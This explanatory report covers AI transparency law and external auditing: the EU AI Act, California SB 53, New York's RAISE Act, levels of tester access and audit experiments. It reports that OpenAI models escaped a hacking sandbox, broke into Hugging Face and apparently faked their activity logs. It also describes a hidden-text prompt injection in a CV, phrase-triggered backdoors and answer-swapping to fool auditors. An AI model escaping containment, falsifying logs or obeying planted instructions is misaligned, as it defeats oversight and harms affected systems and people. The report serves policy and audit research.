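# External auditing and testing access for AI systems under binding transparency rules

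## Which rules require AI developers to disclose, and to whom

External auditing of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI model or product by people who do not work for the company that made it, such as academics, private auditors, specialist testing organisations or officials. How much they can learn depends on the access the company gives them, which ranges from an ordinary chat window to the training data and the inner workings of the model. Until recently, companies decided for themselves what access to give and what to tell the public. The European Union and several US states now require some of this disclosure by law. However, a company can comply with such a law by producing documents whose accuracy outsiders still cannot check.

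The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In the United States, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have statutes for "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

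### A model, a tool and an employer

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Suppose an AI laboratory trains a large language model. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to fill vacancies.

The Act calls both the laboratory and the software firm *providers*. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change that definition. The supermarket chain is a *deployer* because it uses a system under its own authority for something other than private purposes.

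The laboratory's product is a *general-purpose AI model*. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the original statute, defines this as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The ranking tool is therefore a system that contains another company's model, and the two companies have different obligations to different people.

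Developers of general-purpose models that carry *systemic risk* have extra duties. The legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. In practice, regulators start from the amount of computation used in training. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act*, considers this a poor measure. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can gain much of its ability and still fall below the threshold. A specialised model for finding flaws in critical software cannot qualify, because the category includes only general-purpose models. The Commission can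 designate a model on grounds other than computation, so it could include the small model but still not the specialised one.

A system counts as *high-risk* because of what people use it for, even if its model is simple. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas of use, which the National Law Review notes include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment. Annex I lists product-safety laws and covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A provider may conclude that its tool poses no significant risk even though it falls in an Annex III area, but it must then write down its reasoning, register the tool in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask.

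### Who receives what

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, sets out the laboratory's basic duties. The laboratory must keep technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits well and to meet their own legal duties. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

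Article 53 entitles the authorities to test results and the public to a summary of training content, so it gives an academic no right to know how the laboratory tested its model. The software firm's right to information is also limited, because the laboratory may protect its trade secrets when deciding what to pass on. A laboratory that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and makes the weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, is exempt from the duties to the authorities and software firms but must still publish the training summary. This exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

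For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission. The information goes to officials, and Article 55 does not require providers to publish anything.

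The software firm has more paperwork and must complete it earlier. Article 11 of the *EU AI Act* requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to exist before the system goes on sale. The documentation must demonstrate compliance to national authorities and *notified bodies*, the organisations (usually private) that an EU state designates to check products before sale. Small firms may fill in a shorter form. The July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extended this option to somewhat larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps.

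The supermarket chain gets instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, these must state the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy the software firm found in testing, and the known circumstances that could lower it. They must also cover performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". It is hard to see when that would not be appropriate for a hiring tool, since an employer would want to know whether it ranks applicants over fifty as reliably as it ranks thirty-year-olds. But the software firm is the first to judge what the phrase requires.

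The software firm has to vouch for the accuracy of a tool even though it did not train the tool's most important part and may never have seen that part's inner workings. To address this, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies that specifies the information, technical access and other help the software firm needs to comply fully. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union exempts suppliers of open-source components from this rule, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It leaves the terms to the parties, and a start-up negotiating with a large laboratory has little bargaining power.

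An employer can also become the provider by accident. If the supermarket chain skips the specialised tool and uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. Slaughter and May list this among the ways in which a user takes over the provider's obligations. The chatbot's original provider must then give the chain documentation, a list of known failure modes and targeted technical access, including for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do this.

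Applicants receive the least information. *Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and deployers must label deepfakes. A chatbot that interviewed applicants would have to identify itself, but the rule does not cover a ranking that the tool computes out of sight, because applicants do not interact with it directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers, in this case employers, must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, and must tell workers and their representatives before they bring such a system into the workplace. None of these rules requires anyone to give an applicant the tool's error rate.

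Which authority may request the documents depends on who made the tool. If a software firm independent of the laboratory made it, the firm answers to a national *market surveillance authority*, which polices products once they are on sale. If the laboratory or a sister company made it, the AI Office alone oversees it.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

High-risk duties were due to apply to the ranking tool from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and postponed them. According to its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, this was because the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were not ready on time. The table combines the amended dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation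 of the EU AI Act* with the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the relevant articles.

| Date | What starts | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | The laboratory must document its model and inform the software firm |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application | The AI Office can fine the laboratory; an interviewing chatbot must identify itself |
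| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | Relevant if the tool also writes text, such as summaries of applicants |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on sale before 2 August 2025 | The laboratory must comply even if its model is an old one |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the Annex III areas, including Articles 11, 13 and 25 | The software firm owes documentation and instructions; the employer must inform applicants |
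| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Relevant if the employer is a public body |

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the power to fine providers for ignoring them took effect in August 2026. The laboratory must already tell the software firm about the model's limits, but the firm has no duty to the supermarket chain under Article 13 for another year.

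Some tools may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer than that, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, once a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it may keep selling more without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. A firm that starts selling a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore supply it to private employers indefinitely without Article 11 documentation. How much firms will benefit from this in practice is uncertain, since they revise their software constantly. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one looks like a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle whether it is.

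The delay also doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only once the supporting material existed, or by a set date at the latest. The final text has fixed dates instead. Slaughter and May, writing after August 2026, found that the technical standards were still missing and the guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still in draft. In the firm's worst case, the deadline passes before the guidance is available.

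### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, inspection and conformity assessment

People often use these words as synonyms for "somebody checked it", but they describe different activities. Those activities can produce very different results, as the ranking tool shows.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model or system can do, or tends to do. A tester might take a thousand CVs, change only the applicant's name on each, and count how often the ranking changes. Anyone with enough access can run one, including the software firm itself or a public authority. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk.

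*Red teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. Here the tester poses as a dishonest applicant and hides a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank this candidate first. If the trick works, the tester has found a weakness but still does not know how often applicants try it or how the tool treats other applicants.

An *audit* is an independent check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Say the software firm advertises that its rankings do not vary with an applicant's sex. An auditor would ask what the firm measured, on which version and with whose CVs, and might rerun the tests. The firm could do badly in the audit even if its original evaluation was flawless, for instance because it tested last year's version and now sells a newer one.

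In an *inspection*, a public authority examines the company, which is legally required to let it in. A company can usually turn away an auditor it dislikes. If the laboratory sold the ranking tool itself, AI Office officials could enter its premises in the EU, copy its test records and question its staff.

*Conformity assessment* is the EU's term for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For some products, an outside assessor called a notified body carries it out. Among the sensitive areas in Annex III, however, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only in biometrics, such as face recognition, so the software firm will assess its ranking tool itself.

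## When a transparency duty counts as met

The software firm in the example will assess its own ranking tool, so it will produce the evidence that the tool complies. Suppose the tool's instructions for use state that it agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of applicants. Whether the firm has met its duty to disclose the tool's accuracy depends on which of three standards we apply.

The easiest standard to meet is that the firm *filed* a document with something under every required heading. A harder one is that the document is *true and complete*, with accurate figures and nothing the law requires left out. The hardest is that the document is *verifiable*, meaning that someone outside the firm can establish that it is true and complete.

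A firm can file a document and still fail the other two standards. It may have measured the 92% on last year's version, before it replaced the underlying language model. Or 92% may be the correct average, but the figure for applicants over fifty is 75%, and the firm left that out because Article 13 requires results by group only "when appropriate". The supermarket chain cannot detect either problem, because it has a login and a PDF but not the CVs the firm used, the recruiters' verdicts or the old version of the tool. It could pay recruiters to rank a few hundred of its own applicants. But if they agreed with the tool only 80% of the time, the firm could reply that supermarket applicants differ from its test sample, and that might be correct.

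Unverifiable reports are also a problem for honest firms. If a firm tests carefully and reports the poor result for older applicants, its document is true and complete but still not verifiable. Buyers see that this firm admits a weakness and a rival admits none, and they can't tell which tool is better.

### The argument for a right of access

The case for giving outsiders an enforceable right to test AI systems has four premises:

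1. A developer meets a transparency duty only if what it discloses is true and complete.
2. Disclosure alone cannot show that it is.
3. Showing it takes testing, which depends on access that the developer controls.
4. Developers have motives to limit or distort that testing, and the means to do so.

If all four hold, then without enforceable access a developer can assert that it complies, but nobody can show it.

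*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), the state's frontier AI law, treats publishing and truthfulness as separate duties. One provision requires developers to publish certain documents. Another forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a developer can publish a wrong figure under those conditions without breaking the law.

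That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to punish, but it does not determine whether the disclosure achieved its purpose. The developer's sincerity does not help an employer who relies on a wrong figure. The employer may be worse off than with no figure, because without one, it would have been prompted to run a trial. So the premise is best read as a claim about whether the duty achieved its purpose, and it can be true even when the developer is blameless.

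A report can contain redactions and still be as complete as SB 53 requires. The law requires summaries, and it lets developers redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. But readers have to trust that the developer removed the text for a permitted reason and not to hide an embarrassing test result.

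The second premise holds because an honest firm and a dishonest one can publish the same sentence. If the supermarket chain asks for proof of the 92%, the firm can describe its test method, its sample, and its errors by age and sex. More detail makes a lie harder to keep consistent, but it all still comes from the firm. An outsider can check the figure only if the firm hands over something testable, such as the tool together with the CVs and the recruiters' verdicts. People would normally call that disclosure too, so the premise should be narrowed to say that a developer's statements about a system cannot show their own accuracy. Releasing the system might show whether they are accurate, but that means giving access.

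Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, draw a similar distinction. Under the "logic of disclosure", the public gets the documents themselves, with little mediation. Under the "logic of communication", the holder of the information describes or explains something that stays hidden. They argue that the debate on AI has replaced disclosure with explanation. The company being held to account then decides what outsiders see, and nobody checks whether its account is accurate. Secrecy can even grow, because once an explanation counts as transparency, releasing the documents seems unnecessary.

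A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits is one example of the harm that secrecy can do. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt. When victims challenged the decisions, they learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Some officials reportedly justified a decision "because the algorithm said so".

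Busuioc and her co-authors wrote about the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, so their criticism does not automatically apply to the final text. Their distinction is also not entirely clean, because a test log is a raw document, but the firm chose which tests to run and which logs to keep. They accept that disclosure alone is not enough, since somebody must then question the information and be able to impose consequences.

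The experts who advised California before it passed SB 53 reached a similar view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quotes the report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The report gave the example of the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

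Openness rankings measure how much companies disclose, which does not settle whether they have met a transparency duty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the latest edition of an academic scorecard that marks developers out of 100. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest marks in its history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the two share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The Index team attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but having little incentive to be highly transparent.

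Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored thirteen companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. A high score therefore shows that a company disclosed a lot, but the disclosures may not be true. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot measure the law's effect.

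The third and fourth premises are empirical claims. The best test of the third would be an experiment in which researchers know the truth about a model and vary what an auditor may see. If auditors with only public access did as well as auditors with full access, the premise would fail for that kind of claim. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report such experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In one, they trained 1,650 small models, measured how differently each treated two groups, and had simulated auditors with different levels of access estimate the gap. In another, the simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The maker of a ranking tool could cheat in the same way by returning another applicant's score whenever it suspected a test.

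Assessing the fourth premise requires a record of whom developers turned away, what their contracts forbade, what they cut from outsiders' reports, and whether their systems behaved differently under test. It also requires the cases that count against the premise, in which a developer gave outsiders generous access and let them publish a damaging result.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

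California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are useful examples because they rely almost entirely on disclosure. Their wording is nearly identical. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

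Both laws cover "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how they manage catastrophic risk, and a *transparency report* for each new or substantially modified model. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of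 catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The rules require little disclosure about outside evaluators. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and a transparency report must state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Neither law requires a developer to use any, so a report stating that none were involved seems acceptable. A developer that did use some does not have to name them, describe the access they had, or disclose whether it edited their findings.

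Large developers must also assess the risks from models they use internally. They send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential. Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
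| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the Act |
| State power to add reporting duties | None in the Act | Yes, by regulation |

The New York column follows the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The last row may matter most because New York can ask for more detail after an incident without passing a new law.

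### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the definition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But in August a deputy director at the California office that receives incident reports told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

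SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. An earlier draft of the bill was broader, but a late amendment limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis.

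The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found it uncertain whether the models had been deceptive, since they may simply have used every available means to solve their task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, given the limited damage. They concluded that it was unclear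 whether the law required a report, and that the answer was arguably "no".

The broadcaster KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, gave a simpler reason, which was that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The case for deception also grew stronger in late August, after the hearing, when outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That evidence still doesn't show that the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

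Verification is difficult in practice because the developer makes the first judgement about whether a model deceived it, and only the developer holds the logs needed to tell. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law makes reporting conditional on facts that a report is supposed to reveal. When a report is due, it need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The report goes to the state, which will publish only anonymised totals.

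### Could developers stay honest without outside testing?

Defenders of these laws can accept that a document doesn't prove its contents are true and still reject a right of access. They claim that developers will mostly tell the truth because lying is dangerous for them, and that relying on this danger costs far less than sending in testers.

Part of the pressure on large developers comes from their own published frameworks, which they must now follow. *Frontier AI regulations*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes these formerly voluntary commitments as "legally binding". False statements are a separate violation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies, but they could also lose customers, staff and goodwill in the legislature if they are proven to have lied.

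Employees may be the strongest check, since they already have better access than any auditor is likely to get. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An engineer who knows that a published risk assessment is false could use these protections if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell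 (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

Competitors have the skill and motive to test a rival's public claims, but they can't examine models that the rival uses only internally. Incidents can also expose a false claim, and the victim may disclose an incident before the developer does. For example, Hugging Face announced an intrusion five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

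There is also a case for starting small. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends on how well it is carried out and on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current. SB 53 requires a yearly review of that definition, and the reviewers must consider whether outsiders can tell which developers and models it covers.

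This argument weakens the conclusion about access. If lying is risky enough, outsiders have some reason to believe a published statement even if they can't check it. How much reason depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered. Most people file honest tax returns even though the tax office examines few of them, but the tax office can demand receipts. Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but in the statute that power consists of receiving reports, reviewing them and suing. It gives no official a right to test a model. The Attorney General's announced investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion may show how far his other powers reach.

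Some of the people closest to SB 53 already want more than it requires. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the intrusion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

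Fear of exposure is best at deterring lies that several employees know about. It does much less to deter a true but selective report, and nothing about a test that nobody ran. If the software firm never measured how its tool ranks applicants over fifty, its staff have no result to leak, and the firm can truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

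## Levels of access and what each lets a tester find

If the software firm never measured how its tool ranks applicants over fifty, an outside tester could do so with only a login, permission to submit a few thousand CVs, and time to compare the scores. If the firm also claims that it kept applicants' ages out of the training data, the tester would need to inspect that data to check the claim. The scores aren't enough, because a tool can learn to infer age from graduation dates even if its training data doesn't include ages.

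### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into four kinds.

*Black-box access* means that a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to check claims about the outputs, such as how often the tool agrees with recruiters or how differently it scores two groups. One bad output is enough to prove that a fault exists, but testers can't prove that a fault is absent because they can't try every possible input.

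*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's working. A tester might see the probability a language model gave to each possible next word, or the reasoning text it produced before answering. Suppose the ranking tool shows employers only "invite" or "reject", but a tester can also see the scores behind those decisions. Two invited applicants may have scored 0.51 and 0.99, and the tester might notice that the older applicants who are invited score barely above the cutoff, but couldn't tell why from the scores alone.

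*White-box access* gives the tester the model's weights, its activations (the numbers each layer computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. With gradients, a tester can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The tester can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove is still there.

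Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may change its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box tester can only hold many conversations and look for signs of this. A white-box tester can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on. That failure is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, although the classifier may just be poor.

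*Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results, documents and staff. A tester needs it to check claims about the developer's conduct, such as a claim that the firm tested its tool on older applicants before launch. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how, around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula earlier might have made the company justify it.

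But documents can't replace testing. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training settings and starting weights. An auditor who finds few older applicants in the firm's data has good reason to suspect the tool, but must still run it to find out how it treats them.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, and reasoning text as black-box. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which a tester can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box"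 in an audit report unless the report also lists what the tester could do.

### Queries, computing power, time and models without safeguards

A tester with the right kind of access may still be allowed too few queries. Suppose the ranking tool invites about half of all applicants. If a tester submits 100 CVs from older applicants and 100 from younger ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two invitation rates is about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 1.4 points. A developer can therefore make an audit inconclusive by capping the number of queries, without denying access.

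Some tests also need a lot of computing power. OpenAI once asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests, explaining that the large worst-case experiments required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. The reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI addressed them. But a reviewer in that position can check whether the company's experiment was well designed, and has to trust the company about what happened when it ran.

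Short access periods limit what testers can attempt. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. In 2025, Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testers looking for dangerous abilities need a version of the model without its safeguards. A commercial chatbot has usually had safety training, and separate filters may block some questions and answers. If the chatbot doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards prevented an answer. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't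 been trained to refuse requests, and let testers switch the filters off.

Testers who know how a model was trained know where to look. If a developer says that it removed virology papers from the training data, a tester can check whether the model still has any of that knowledge. If the developer also shares its internal results, the tester can spend a short visit on questions the developer hasn't investigated.

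### Attempts to define standard levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They intend the levels to match three readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which does not explain what the word means in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
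|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, filters that can be switched off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics included in and excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, output probabilities, control over how the model selects words, the filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
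| AL3 | Activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives a tester far more access than an ordinary customer has. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already provide AL2, because API controls, confidentiality agreements and similar safeguards would contain most of the risk. They based the first two levels largely on what companies had publicly reported giving evaluators. That makes the levels realistic, but it also means that companies partly set their own standard, and "best practice" would fall if they all gave evaluators less.

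In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the company as well as its models, and to have deeper access when an audit is meant to give more assurance. They list the sources an auditor might use under six headings. The table shortens their list and adds a question each kind of source could help answer.

| Category | Examples | A question it could help answer |
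|---|---|---|
| System access | Queries, versions with few safeguards, fine-tuning, activations, weights | Could the model assist a cyberattack if its filters failed? |
| System information | Training documentation, internal test results, logs, records of computing use | Did the company publish only its favourable results? |
| Governance and process | Board minutes, approval emails, internal reports, staff interviews | Who approved the release, and what did they know? |
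| Operations and context | Sitting in on meetings, following a procedure from start to finish | Do staff do what the written policy says? |
| External feedback | User complaints, letters from researchers | Had anybody warned the company? |
| Public information | Published model documentation, regulatory filings, research papers | Do the public statements match the private records? |

To check whether a large developer follows its published framework, which SB 53 requires it to do, an auditor would need documents and interviews as well as access to the model. The model's weights alone would not show who approved its release or whether staff followed the policy.

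### The dispute over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, and some companies wanted to keep it that way. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

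Testers can't try every possible input, so they pick the ones that seem relevant and miss faults that only an unusual input would trigger. In an extreme case, called a *backdoor*, the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase has almost no chance of typing it. Developers who know the test questions can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

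Black-box testers also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the filter may be easy to bypass. Testers can't rely on asking the model why it made a decision either, because language models' explanations tend not to reflect their actual reasoning.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that black-box attacks on language models can be competitive with white-box ones. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an openly available model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access without the developer's permission, if the open model is similar enough to the closed one.

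Cen and Alur, by contrast, concluded that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should get. A model's outputs are direct evidence of how the finished model behaves, while its training data and source code are only indirect evidence. Black-box tests also expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. The papers differ on how often an auditor needs more than black-box access, but neither measured this.

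### What more access bought in a controlled experiment

Goyal and colleagues measured it in November 2026 for three audit tasks, using a small neural network, called a *probe*, as a simulated auditor. They varied three things together: how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it contained, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

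The first task was the one with 1,650 small models, in which the probe estimated each model's fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The models were classifiers that each took five numbers as input, one of which marked the group. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

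Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the classifier's interior cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is defined by outputs, and the best way to estimate an average is to collect more of the values being averaged.

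The second task was to catch a developer that swapped in the response to a different input. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers and measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

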